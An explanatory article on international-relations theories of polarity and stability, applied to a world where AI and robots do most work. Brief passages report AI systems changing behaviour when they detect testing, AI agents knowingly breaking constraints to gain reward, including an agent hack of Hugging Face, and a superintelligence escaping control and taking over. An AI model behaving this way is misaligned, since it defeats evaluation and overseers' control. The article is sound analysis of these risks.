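# Would an AI-driven world settle into a stable balance of power among large nations?

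## What would a stable distribution of power mean?

States have no government above them, so each must protect itself and therefore watches how strong the others are. Scholars of international relations call the division of strength among states the distribution of power, and one of their oldest arguments is about which distributions last and which end in war. The argument is mostly about great powers, meaning states strong enough that every other state must take them into account in a major war.

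Artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the question of whether large states can reach a stable balance of power. If AI and robots did most economic work, the sources of national strength might change, and large states might need one another less than they do now. Their shares of world power could then settle or keep shifting, or one state could come to dominate. Any of these outcomes could happen with or without a major war.

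### What makes a state powerful

A state's power is its capacity to prevail in disputes with other states, by force if necessary. Only war tests this capacity directly, so scholars measure its components instead. One is economic output, which pays for the others. Armed force is the component a state can use immediately, technology determines how much a given army or factory can do, and population has traditionally supplied workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

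The best-known measure of national power is the Composite Index of National Capability, which the American political scientist J. David Singer created in 1963. It averages a state's share of the world total in six quantities: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. For 2007 it gave China 0.199, the United States 0.142 and India 0.073. Few people who followed military affairs in 2007 would have put China first. Much of China's lead comes from the choice of quantities, three of which count people. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research body, ranks powers in Asia on 131 indicators that include diplomatic and cultural influence, and in 2025 it put the United States ahead of China, with 80.5 points to 73.7.

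In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley argues against measuring power by gross indicators such as GDP. He would instead count net resources, which are a state's assets minus its liabilities. A large population produces a lot, but its people also need food, medical care and support in old age, and a government can only use abroad what remains after meeting those needs. By this measure, China looks weaker than its size suggests.

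AI complicates both methods. New technology has raised such doubts before. In *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age*, Tellis and colleagues (2000) examined the suspicion that the postindustrial economy had transformed the bases of power and made the old indices outdated. AI adds a more specific reason for doubt, because labour might become a product of capital. A person takes some twenty years to raise and train, whereas another copy of an AI system needs only more chips and the electricity to run them. Another robot needs metal, motors and a factory, and money can buy all of these inputs. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AIs able to copy themselves could come to far outnumber people.

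A textbook formula illustrates how this affects a populous state's advantage. Output is K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital (machines, buildings, chips) and L is labour. If two countries own equal capital and one has four times as many people, the larger country's output is 4^(2/3), or about 2.5, times the other's. If each country then gains machine workers equal to ten times the smaller population, each as good as a person, the ratio of labour falls from 4:1 to 14:11, and the larger country's output is only about 1.17 times the smaller one's. These numbers are invented, and it is a strong assumption that a machine can replace a person perfectly, but the direction of the effect seems hard to avoid. The more machine labour there is, the less a large population is worth in itself, and the more depends on who can build and power the machines. In Beckley's terms, people would add less to a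 state's assets, while the cost of supporting them would remain.

An index based on counts of people and steel output could therefore mislead badly in such a world. Energy would probably still belong in it, but computing power, which Singer's index omits, would have to be added.

### Three meanings of stability

*Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) defines a system of states as stable to the degree that it will probably keep its essential characteristics, with no nation dominant, most members surviving and no large-scale war. Because this definition combines several conditions, calling a system unstable does not show which one failed. If domination, destruction and war each had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of avoiding all three would be about 73 per cent. A government could not tell from that figure whether to prepare for conquest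 or for a war that nobody wins.

In their 1989 book *The Balance of Power*, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguished two kinds of stability. System stability means that no state faces the loss of its sovereignty. Resource stability is stricter, since the division of wealth and power may change only because some economies are more vigorous than others. A later article, *Balance of Power and System Stability*, defines system stability as every state being able to guarantee its own existence, and resource stability as every state being able to guarantee both its existence and its present resources. Resource stability therefore implies system stability, but not vice versa. In discussions of great powers, system stability can have a narrower meaning, that no great power is eliminated, whatever happens to smaller states.

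The definition of resource stability rules out gains at other states' expense, such as through conquest or extortion, but it allows one state to outgrow the others, which matters a good deal for AI. Two economies that start equal and grow at 3 and 2 per cent a year will have about 62 and 38 per cent of their combined output after fifty years, even if neither takes anything from the other. For their shares to last, states therefore need protection from one another and either roughly equal growth or something that offsets the difference.

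Peace, meaning the absence of war between great powers, is a separate question, and in eighteenth-century Europe the same great powers survived without it. The five great powers around the middle of the century were Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia. They fought one another in the War of the Austrian Succession (1740–48) and the Seven Years' War (1756–63), and Britain and France were at war again in 1778. Their shares of power also shifted, as Prussia seized the rich province of Silesia from Austria in 1740 and kept it, and France lost Canada to Britain. Yet all five powers still existed in 1789. Prussia narrowly survived the Seven Years' War, partly because the Russian empress Elizabeth died in January 1762 and her successor made peace.

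In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took part of Poland so that none of them would gain on the other two, and by 1795 the Polish state no longer existed. On the strict definition of system stability, which covers every state, this was a failure, but among the great powers it was closer to a method of keeping the balance. A stable division of power among large states might therefore still be ruinous for a country between them.

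In the Cold War, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, but the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, leaving only one of the two great powers. Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international politics, drew a similar contrast in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), where he treated a world of several great powers as durable but prone to war and a world of two as more peaceful but less durable. Whether he was right is a question for the theory of polarity, which concerns how the number of great powers affects their behaviour.

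### AGI, an AI-driven economy and self-sufficiency

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Definitions differ in how capable the AI must be. Rendall and colleagues require it to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and they reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond that. Running a country's farms, mines and shipyards would also take robots. In an AI-driven economy, AI systems and robots together do most of the work, including most of the work of making more AI systems and robots.

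Self-sufficiency is a state's ability to keep its economy and armed forces running without imports. It comes in degrees, and complete self-sufficiency is called autarky. It also depends on the length of time considered, since a country with large stockpiles may manage without imports for a year but not for three.

An AI-driven economy would not necessarily be self-sufficient. A state that can manufacture its own labour has one less reason to buy from abroad, but labour is only one input. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so at present the machines that would replace foreign workers themselves depend on foreign factories. *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the American policy research organisation RAND, argues that the rapid advance of AI will frustrate states' ambitions for self-reliance.

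By October 2026 AI systems did a good deal of cognitive work, but nothing like an AI-driven economy existed anywhere. Rendall and colleagues write that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision, had taken on a crucial role in AI engineering. They add that the most advanced systems could often tell when they were being tested and sometimes changed their behaviour accordingly. People disagree about when AGI will arrive. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts put an even chance on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues observe that forecasts have quickly moved earlier since then and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. A few say it is already here, including Chen and colleagues, who wrote in *Nature* in 2026 that the evidence for human-level AI was clear. Some of the disagreement is over the definition of AGI, because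 a system can meet a lenient definition years before it meets a strict one. Some is about AI's effects outside the laboratory, where sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas must still get through procurement and production before they change anything.

### The transition and the long run

People who make predictions about AI and world power often talk past each other because they are describing different periods. The transition is the period when capabilities are changing fast. The long run begins when growth has slowed, perhaps because of physical limits, or when the technology has spread to every large state through sale, copying, espionage or independent work. In its research on AGI, RAND similarly distinguishes the security problems on the path to a world with AGI from those within such a world.

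Speed makes the transition hard. More than half the participants in the 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that technological development would become more than ten times faster within about five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times the old pace, a state one year behind would lack what used to be a decade's progress. Two equal economies growing at 30 and 20 per cent a year, instead of 3 and 2, would reach the 62 to 38 split in about six years, roughly the length of one government's defence plan. Growth models are needed to judge whether such a lead would keep widening.

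AI would also make it harder for governments to judge their relative power. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two rival governments could each conclude that they would win a war. They could also fear that the balance was about to shift against them, an explanation of war that goes back to Thucydides. These effects could be weaker if superintelligence developed slowly, because states and societies would have time to adapt. An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress by speeding up AI research, would leave them very little time.

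The long-run question is where each state's share of power would settle and whether anything would later shift it. The question for the transition is whether anyone would start a war before then. A division of power could be durable once reached and still be a poor prediction, because one side has reason to strike during several years of the transition. It is just as possible that a calm transition would end with a single dominant state. The long-run outcome also depends on what the transition leaves behind, including how many great powers remain.

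### The assumption that states stay in control

Most work on AI and the balance of power assumes that each state keeps control of its AI systems, so that a more capable system means a stronger state, but there are reasons to doubt this. In the 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence of AI already knowingly breaking rules meant to constrain it, in pursuit of the rewards it was trained on, including an incident in which AI agents from the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, which evaluates AI systems, both published reports on the incident in August 2026. It shows that developers can already fail to control their systems, but those agents were far from superintelligent, and it is weak evidence of whether a government could control a superintelligence.

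If states lost control, national shares of power would no longer indicate who decides what happens. Deterrence works on governments that fear for their cities, and treaties bind governments that can make their own forces comply. Neither would do much to restrain an AI system pursuing its own aims. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence beyond human control might end up at the top of a world hierarchy. The distribution of power could then be extremely stable even though states held none of it.

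## Are two great powers more stable than several?

Older writers on the balance of power mostly thought it worked best among several great powers, because a threatened state then had more than one possible ally. After 1945 only the United States and the Soviet Union still counted as great powers, so on this view the world had become more dangerous. Waltz (1964), in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, argued instead that a bipolar world, with two great powers, was safer than a multipolar one, with three or more. He developed the case in his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics*.

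### Waltz's case for two

Much of the argument is about how much a government has to guess. In a bipolar world, each great power knows which state to worry about. If there are five great powers and one is thinking of attacking another, each of the remaining three could join the attacker, join the defender or stay out, which gives 27 possible line-ups. Waltz (2000) continued to hold that uncertainty about relative strength multiplies as the number of powers grows, and that the strength and cohesion of coalitions are hard to estimate. In 1914, Germany's leaders went to war hoping that Britain would stay neutral, but Britain joined the war against them.

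Relying on allies can make a world of several great powers less stable. A state can respond to a rival's growing strength by finding allies, which Waltz called external balancing, or by building up its own economy and forces, which he called internal balancing. In a multipolar world, a great power usually needs allies, and may need them so much that it follows them into their quarrels, as Germany followed Austria-Hungary in 1914. It may also leave them to restrain the rival. In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that someone else would stop Germany. With only two great powers, neither can expect anyone else to restrain its rival.

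A defection matters less when two states hold most of the strength. If five equal powers are split three against two, the larger alliance has 60 percent of the total strength, and losing one member to the other side reduces its share to 40 percent. If two superpowers hold 40 percent each and four small states hold 5 percent each, with two small states on either side, one small state's defection moves the balance only from 50–50 to 55–45. The United States could withstand the communist victory in China in 1949, and the Soviet Union could withstand its own break with China about a decade later.

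Waltz accepted that two powers watching each other this closely would overreact, treating every small conflict as a test. He thought overreaction was the lesser evil because it costs money and leads to limited wars, whereas miscalculation can lead to a general war. The limited wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people, so his claim is only about peace between great powers.

### More powers, more pairs

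Deutsch and Singer published the case for multipolarity in the same year. With n powers there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so two powers form one pair and five form ten. They argued that with more pairs, states that quarrel over one issue are more likely to need each other on another. In 1898, for example, British and French forces confronted each other at Fashoda on the upper Nile. France gave way, partly because its government saw Germany as the greater danger and did not want Britain as an enemy too. A purely bipolar world has no third power to make either side hold back in this way.

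Deutsch and Singer also argued that a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before a dispute can escalate to war. With n powers, a government that divides its attention equally among the others gives each 1/(n−1) of it, which is all of it with two powers and a quarter with five. The more powers there are, the fewer pairs reach the minimum.

Five powers form ten pairs that could go to war, while two powers form only one. If each of the five divides its attention equally among the other four, each rival receives a quarter of the attention it would receive in a two-power world. If the risk of war within a pair is proportional to the attention that one side gives the other, each pair's risk also falls to a quarter, but the expected number of wars is 2.5 times as high as with two powers. If escalation instead takes attention from both sides, so that the risk is proportional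 to the product of their shares, each pair's risk falls to a sixteenth and the expected number of wars falls to about 0.6 of the two-power level. Counting pairs therefore favours multipolarity only under certain assumptions about how attention leads to escalation.

Deutsch and Singer thought that balance-of-power politics among several states destroys itself in the long run, as states drop out and no new ones replace them. They still judged a tightly divided bipolar world less stable in both the short and the long run. Waltz took nearly the opposite view in his 1993 article, arguing that multipolar systems last, but their members fight.

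### The danger from a declining power

Both sides of this debate paid more attention to the number of powers than to whether any of them was declining. The American political scientist Dale Copeland objected in 1996 that a major war typically begins with a state that is strong now but expects to fall behind, and that such a state has more reason to fight when it has only one rival. If one of four equal powers attacks, it may face a coalition three times as strong. Even if it wins, the war may weaken it so much that the powers that stayed out overtake it. A declining state would therefore need to be much stronger than any single rival before a war looked worthwhile. With only two powers, it would face no such coalition, so it might attack when it is only as strong as its rival, or even slightly weaker.

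Copeland also complained that the case for bipolar peace rested on a single example, the Cold War. Common examples of earlier bipolar rivalries are Athens and Sparta, and later Rome and Carthage, and both pairs fought ruinous wars. But the Soviet Union was clearly in decline by the 1980s and did not attack. The obvious explanation is nuclear weapons, which made war disastrous for the attacker however bad its prospects were otherwise. If so, Copeland's mechanism and Waltz's conclusion could both be right, because the mechanism could have been present in the Cold War but too weak to outweigh the danger of nuclear war.

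### One great power

If two great powers are safer than several, one might be safer still. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) argued, contrary to conventional wisdom, that American dominance after the Cold War was durable and peaceful. He thought the United States was so far ahead that competing for first place made little sense, and that the main threat to this arrangement was an American failure to stay involved abroad.

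Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, disputed that unipolarity was peaceful, though he accepted that the American lead was enormous. The American budget for military research alone equalled 80 per cent of China's total defence spending, yet the United States had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since the Cold War ended. Under bipolarity, a minor power at odds with one superpower could seek protection from the other, but under unipolarity it has no such sponsor. It must defend itself, and its attempts to do so, for example by seeking nuclear weapons, can lead to war with the dominant state. If the dominant state instead withdraws from a region, it removes a restraint on conflicts there.

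Much of this disagreement is about which wars to count. A world with one great power cannot have a war between great powers, so by that measure unipolarity is peaceful by definition. Wohlforth therefore needs to show that the states just below the top also compete less. He argues in *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* that they do because people care about their standing relative to others for its own sake, as well as about safety and wealth, and there is less standing to contest when one state is clearly first. Military competition among major powers stayed very low under unipolarity, but many scholars doubt that unipolarity was the cause, as Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2012) acknowledge in the book version of the same essay.

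### Who needs whom

Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook tried to turn the balance of power into a theory with definite assumptions. *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (1986) assumes that leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, states try to maximise a single divisible resource, which also decides their conflicts. Their 1989 book with Gregory Rose builds on this work and defines system stability and resource stability, which were introduced earlier.

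In the simplest version, the total amount of the resource is constant, the coalition with more of it always wins, the winners divide what the losers had, and fighting uses up none of it. Suppose three states, A, B and C, hold 40, 35 and 25 per cent. Any two of them can beat the third, and this protects C. If A and B divided C between them, only those two would remain, and whichever had less than half would lose everything next. Neither would accept a division that put the other above 50 per cent, so that is the most A can hope for. C can offer A the same result without a war by handing over 10 per cent of the total, which leaves A with 50, B with 35 and C with 15. C loses two-fifths of its resources but survives, so the system is stable in the sense that no state is eliminated, even though the division of resources changes.

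According to the theorem, the new division is resource-stable because one state now holds exactly half. B and C together can match A but not beat it. A could beat either of them with the other's help, but neither would help on terms that pushed A above half, since A could then absorb its partner. A has nothing to gain by fighting, so it has no reason to break its bargain with C. Such self-enforcement matters in international politics, and *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990) uses a model with no outside authority to enforce agreements.

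B could attack C alone, and if it won, A and B would hold 50 each. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that only a coalition with more than half the total can win. That assumption makes sense if A would defend C, but A would lose nothing by standing aside, so its own holdings give it no reason to intervene.

If A, B and C have shares of 55, 30 and 15, B and C cannot protect themselves by bargaining with A. Together they have only 45, so A can absorb both, and any concession they make strengthens it. The Three Kingdoms of third-century China, one of the historical three-power systems covered in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, came close to these proportions. Surviving registers give populations of about 4.4 million for Wei, 2.3 million for Wu and 0.9 million for Shu, or roughly 58, 30 and 12 per cent. Shu and Wu were allies for most of the period, but Wei conquered Shu in 263 and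 Wei's successor conquered Wu in 280. The simple model leaves out the difficulty of attacking, so it cannot explain why this took some sixty years. Mountains protected Shu, and the Yangtze protected Wu.

The same assumptions make bipolarity extremely fragile. If two states hold 51 and 49 per cent of resources, the larger absorbs the smaller, and only exact equality is safe. With three or more states, many different divisions allow every state to survive. The fragility of bipolarity comes almost entirely from the assumption that war causes no losses, so it is weak evidence against Waltz. If the larger state would lose more than 49 by conquering the smaller, it has no reason to attack, and the division can last indefinitely. Losses in a nuclear war would be far greater than that. The full theory of Ordeshook and colleagues includes war losses, geography, economic growth and preventive war,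 and these additions probably matter more for a world of nuclear-armed states than the theorem about exactly half.

### Power and the division of benefits

A separate dispute is whether any two states are safer when they are equally strong. Balance-of-power theorists say they are, since neither can expect to win easily. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski thought two states were safer when one was much stronger, because the stronger side can get what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to fight. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, pointed out that a weaker state is more likely to give in to any particular demand, but that its rival will also demand more.

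To see which effect prevails, Powell modelled two states bargaining over territory. State 1 holds a share q and State 2 holds the rest. In a war, State 1 would win all the territory with probability p, but fighting would cause it losses that it values at c₁, measured as a share of the territory. Its expected payoff from war is therefore p − c₁, and it prefers war to the status quo if this is greater than q. If State 2 knew c₁, it would offer State 1 exactly p − c₁, just enough to prevent war. But State 2 does not know c₁. A larger offer makes an attack less likely but gives away more territory if State 1 accepts, so State 2 often does best by making an offer that leaves some risk of war.

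In Powell's example, each state thinks the other's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If State 2's own cost is c₂, it would ideally offer p − (1 − c₂)/2, which leaves a chance of (1 − c₂)/2 that State 1 attacks. If that offer would give State 1 less than it already has, State 2 offers the status quo instead. Averaged over all possible costs, the chance of war is d − d² when d, the absolute difference between p and q, is at most 1/2, and 1/4 when d is larger.

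| State 1's chance of winning (p) | State 1's share of territory (q) | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

Powell's main result is that war is least likely when the division of benefits matches the division of power. Two equally powerful states are safe if they divide the territory equally, but at considerable risk if one of them holds most of it. A state that is four times as likely to win as its rival is no threat if it already has four-fifths of the territory. The exact numbers mean little, and Powell notes that the ceiling of 1/4 comes from his assumption about costs. But the main result holds for any states that are not risk-seeking. The model also shows that war does not require a disagreement about who is stronger, because both states know each side's chance of winning.

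Powell's model has only two states, so it leaves out the coalitions that are central to Niou and Ordeshook's analysis. It also holds the distribution of power fixed, so gaining territory does not make a state stronger. The rules of bargaining also matter. In a model by James Fearon, one state seizes something and the other must accept the loss or fight, and the chance of war does not depend on the distribution of power. In Powell's model, states can make offers and counteroffers, but neither can seize anything without starting a war. Which model fits better may depend on the dispute, since a state can occupy an undefended island overnight but cannot easily do the same to a defended province.

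### What the historical record can settle

Scholars have tried to answer these questions by counting wars. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey measured how concentrated capabilities were among the major powers from 1820 to 1965 and compared this with the amount of war that followed. An even distribution was associated with less war in the nineteenth century and more in the twentieth. Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss studied which conflicts between 1815 and 1965 escalated and found equality safer. William Moul studied serious disputes among the European great powers between 1815 and 1939 and found preponderance safer. Woosang Kim reached the same conclusion in work that included the great-power wars between 1648 and 1815. Edward Mansfield found that very even and very concentrated distributions were both safer than those in between. Powell, who surveyed these results, reports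 two further studies that found no significant relation.

Powell suggests that these studies disagree partly because they generally did not control for the division of benefits. If his model is right, a study that compares equal and unequal pairs of states without accounting for whether either state was dissatisfied could find that equal pairs are more peaceful, less peaceful or no different. The studies also measure different things. Some compare pairs of states and others compare whole systems, and a concentration index measures how unevenly power is distributed, not how many great powers there are. Europe in 1914 was multipolar by any count, but its powers had formed two opposing blocs, so it also had some features of a bipolar system.

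The main problem in judging how polarity affects stability is that there are few cases. Hopf (1991) criticised Waltz for basing his claim that bipolar systems are more stable on three periods, the multipolar ones before each world war and the bipolar Cold War. Hopf studied Europe from 1495 to 1559, when the system's polarity changed, and found it about equally unstable throughout. He attributed this to the balance between offence and defence, in which he included military technology, leaders' beliefs about strategy, and how easily a conqueror could turn captured resources into further power. His study gives good reason to be cautious about Waltz's inference, but it covers only one case, from about five centuries ago.

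The only clear modern case of bipolarity is the Cold War. Nuclear weapons arrived at the same time as bipolarity and remained throughout, so no statistical method can separate the effects of the two using that case alone. Waltz later described both as big changes whose effects spread through the whole system. The length of the Cold War peace is also weaker evidence for bipolarity than it seems. If the yearly chance of a great-power war were 3 per cent, about one 45-year period in four would pass without one by luck. Europe's great powers also went 43 years without fighting one another in a multipolar system, from 1871 until the First World War began in 1914.

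Scholars disagree about how many great powers there are now. Toft, in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, describes a return to two, while *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* counts three: China, Russia and the United States. The count also affects how we classify the Cold War. American and Chinese armies fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, so if China already counted as a great power, the Cold War included a great-power war and was not strictly bipolar.

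### If total output grows quickly

Rapid growth does not by itself change which coalitions can win, because if every state's output doubles, their shares stay the same. The assumption of a constant total is therefore less restrictive than it seems, but unequal growth matters. Suppose that A, B and C again start with 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the total, and that output alone decides wars. If A grows at 3 per cent a year and the others at 2, A passes half of the total after about 42 years. If the rates are 30 and 20 per cent, it does so after about five, and B and C would have to notice the danger, agree on what to do and act within that time. The theorem about a state with exactly half also stops being useful, because a state that holds half and grows faster than the rest will soon hold more than half. C's concession of 10 would therefore protect it only briefly. Whether A would keep growing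 faster depends on the economics of AI, which the theory of alliances does not cover.

Rapid growth would probably strengthen one part of Waltz's case. If a great power has the inputs, including advanced chips, to build computing centres and robot factories at home, it can match a rival through its own efforts faster than before and needs allies less. The argument about miscalculation looks weaker, since a government can know which state is its rival without knowing how strong that rival will be next year. Toft mentions a long-standing complaint that neorealism, the school of thought Waltz founded, is too static, and the complaint would have more force if shares of power moved this fast.

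AI might weaken Deutsch and Singer's argument about attention, because a government with as many machine analysts as it could pay for might watch four rivals as closely as it now watches one. Cross-cutting ties would still restrain states that needed one another, but perhaps not states that had become self-sufficient. Copeland's argument, by contrast, gets stronger, because a state that expects to fall far behind in five years has a more urgent reason to fight than one facing fifty years of slow decline.

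Monteiro (2013), in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, concludes that the United States could remain dominant in a nuclear world, and advises it to defend the military status quo while accommodating the economic rise of other powers, China above all. That advice is easier to follow when a rival needs decades to turn new wealth into military power. If AI-run factories could cut that to a few years, the dominant state might see accommodating a rival's growth as little different from giving up its own lead.

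Powell's result would still apply, but only to some of the benefits. A country can use the output of its own new factories without anyone else's consent, so a good part of the benefits would automatically grow with its power. Power and benefits would be mismatched over things that growth does not enlarge, such as territory, control of sea routes and votes in international institutions. Suppose two equal powers share these things equally, and one then outgrows the other until their outputs reach the 62 to 38 split that fast growth could produce in about six years. If the chance of winning a war matched the share of output, the larger power's chance of winning would exceed its share of these things by 0.12, and the chance of war in Powell's example would be about 11 per cent. Governments could reduce the risk by revising the division as power shifted, but they have rarely revised such things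 that quickly. The United Nations Security Council, for example, has had the same five permanent seats since 1945.

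## How many great powers would an AI economy support?

Theories of polarity take the number of great powers as given and predict how they will behave. An AI-driven economy could change that number, because it would change what a state must own to be a great power. If the machines are cheap, a dozen states might keep up; if they are very expensive, only one or two might. Much of the policy literature starts from two. For example, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American defence think tank CNAS, covers how AGI would shape competition between the United States and China. Two may be the right number, but that depends on costs and on how one measures the size of a state.

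### Who is large now

To compare countries' output, economists convert it into dollars either at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries. The output figures below come from International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts for 2026. The electricity and manufacturing figures are rounded estimates for 2024. The computing row comes from a 2025 dataset of large AI computing clusters by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

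| Share of world total (per cent) | United States | China | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output at market prices | 25.5 | 16.8 | 17.8 | 3.2 |
| Output at PPP | 14.6 | 19.9 | 13.8 | 8.6 |
| Large AI computing clusters | about 75 | about 15 | about 5 | very little |
| Electricity generation | 14 | 32 | 9 | 7 |
| Manufacturing | 17 | 28 | 16 | 3 |

The United States leads in output at market prices and, by a wide margin, in AI computing, while China leads on every other measure. The computing figures are the least reliable because the dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, Chinese owners disclose little, and companies everywhere have added a lot of capacity since the data were collected.

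Which measure of output is better depends on whether a state imports what it needs or produces it at home. A state that imports its chips pays world prices for them, so its output at market prices better indicates how many it can afford. When it builds its own power stations and employs its own engineers, the same money buys more, and PPP is more accurate. China's position therefore improves with each part of the AI economy that it learns to make at home.

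India's rank depends most on whether output is measured at purchasing power parity (PPP) or at market prices. It is the third-largest national economy at PPP but only the sixth at market prices. For 2025, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives it 18.2 per cent of the world's people, 8.2 per cent of output at PPP and 2.5 per cent of exports. *The World in PPP* (2026), from the council that advises India's prime minister on the economy (EAC-PM), puts the output share at 8.5 per cent and cites an IMF forecast of 9.7 per cent by 2030. At that pace, India would reach the present American share in about 2050. If AI transformed production before then, India's large workforce would matter less.

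### What it costs to take part

A state that wants its own frontier AI, meaning AI as capable as any in existence, needs advanced chips, data centres to house them and a large, steady supply of electricity. It needs these both to train models on data and to run them once trained. In an AI-driven economy, running the models would probably take far more chips and power than training them.

A data centre drawing one gigawatt all year uses about as much electricity as 700,000 Americans. Any large state could easily power one, but a hundred would use about 9 per cent of China's 2024 electricity generation, 20 per cent of America's and 43 per cent of India's. China therefore has much more room than America or India to add data centres before AI competes with the rest of its economy for power, provided it can get the chips.

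Skilled people cluster in certain places, so they are scarcer elsewhere than their total number would lead one to expect. In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) point to research universities, venture capital and skilled immigration, which reinforce one another in ways that are hard for competitors to copy. Researchers can also emigrate, so a state can lose this advantage faster than it could lose a power grid.

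A country with the best AI but few factories would have trouble turning designs into machines. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54 per cent of the world total, while the United States installed about 34,000 and India about 9,000. On present figures, the United States is short of factories and China is short of advanced chips, and it isn't obvious which shortage is easier to fix.

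These inputs can all be measured in money. Pavel and colleagues cite Microsoft's plan to spend $80 billion in a single fiscal year, which is about 0.25 per cent of American output in 2026 but 2 per cent of India's. Suppose a state can spend 5 per cent of its output on staying at the frontier, which is more than most states spend on their armed forces. The number of states that can afford to stay there then depends on the yearly cost. The costs here are hypothetical, and the outputs are the 2026 forecasts at market prices.

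| Yearly cost | Output needed | States that could pay |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 trillion | Fifteen, from the United States down to Spain |
| $200 billion | $4 trillion | United States, China, Germany, Japan, United Kingdom, India |
| $1 trillion | $20 trillion | United States, China |
| $1.5 trillion | $30 trillion | United States |

No single state has a GDP between Germany's $5.5 trillion and China's $21.5 trillion, so any yearly cost from about $275 billion to $1.08 trillion leaves exactly two great powers. Bipolarity is therefore fairly robust at market prices. It is less robust at PPP, because India could then pay up to about $960 billion and would be a third power over most of that range. The European Union (EU) could also pay $1 trillion if it acted as one state.

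A smaller economy could still support advanced AI in two ways. Its companies can recover their costs from customers abroad, which is how Taiwan, with an output of about $1 trillion, came to host the world's leading chipmaker. The cost of building advanced AI could also fall. Pavel and colleagues note that an unexpected breakthrough might sharply reduce the resources needed, and that the finished product is mostly software, which spreads easily if its owners allow it.

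### How far behind the followers are

The gap between the leading AI models and the rest looks small when measured in time. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anybody can download and run, were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

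*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, compares this pattern to a rubber band because the frontier pulls ahead and open models then close the gap within months. Späth calls this the main reason second-tier states still have access to near-frontier AI. He expects it to last only as long as imitators can keep reproducing the leaders' models at lower cost, which the leading firms are trying to prevent.

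A seven-month lag between models is only part of the gap between states. If two states have equally good models but one has five times the computing power, it can run about five times as many copies, and in an AI-driven economy the copies are the workforce. The American share of computing power in Epoch's dataset is roughly five times the Chinese share. Open models don't close the gap in the capacity to build AI either. When a Chinese company releases one, India immediately gets access to better AI without becoming more able to build the next model itself.

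The published lag may also be too short, because it is measured on models that outsiders can test, and a developer can use its best system internally before releasing it. A seven-month lag would also matter more if AI sped up technological progress.

However, a state may not need frontier AI models for what it wants to do. Ukraine trains none, yet Späth counts more than 200 companies there that work on AI-powered drones, and in April 2026 the Ukrainian army took an enemy position using only unmanned machines. The software that guides a drone to a tank must fit on the drone, so a giant data centre helps less with this task than with designing a weapon or planning a campaign. As an example of planning, Späth reports that in American tests, a 20-person targeting team using a system that drew on an American frontier model matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person team of the 2003 invasion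 of Iraq.

Pavel and colleagues leave open whether a "fast follower" could get most of the benefits of AI or would fail for lack of computing power. Ukraine's experience suggests that a follower can get most of the benefits in present-day warfare, but it is much weaker evidence about an economy in which the number of machine workers determines total output.

### Can middle powers keep up?

Middle powers have real weight in world politics, but less than the leading states. Many seek strategic autonomy, meaning few enough foreign dependencies to act as they choose. In a RAND essay, Salman Ahmed and Matan Chorev warn that middle powers expecting to gain relative weight may find that AI widens the gap between them and the great powers. They analyse AI as a stack, a set of layers that a state needs to turn AI into power. Späth uses the same idea and concludes more bluntly that no state except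 the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every layer, however much it spends. The others can only choose among kinds of "managed dependency".

Cambridge economists are more hopeful for the middle powers. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) argues that the idea of a race is misleading for every country but the two leaders, because it suggests that the others must pick a side. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactures consists of components, and buyers have some options in most parts of the AI stack. The essay recommends supporting open models and favouring domestic suppliers in public purchasing. Vietnam combines foreign partnerships with a national technology company, FPT, and its own research on language models, and India sells its digital public infrastructure abroad.

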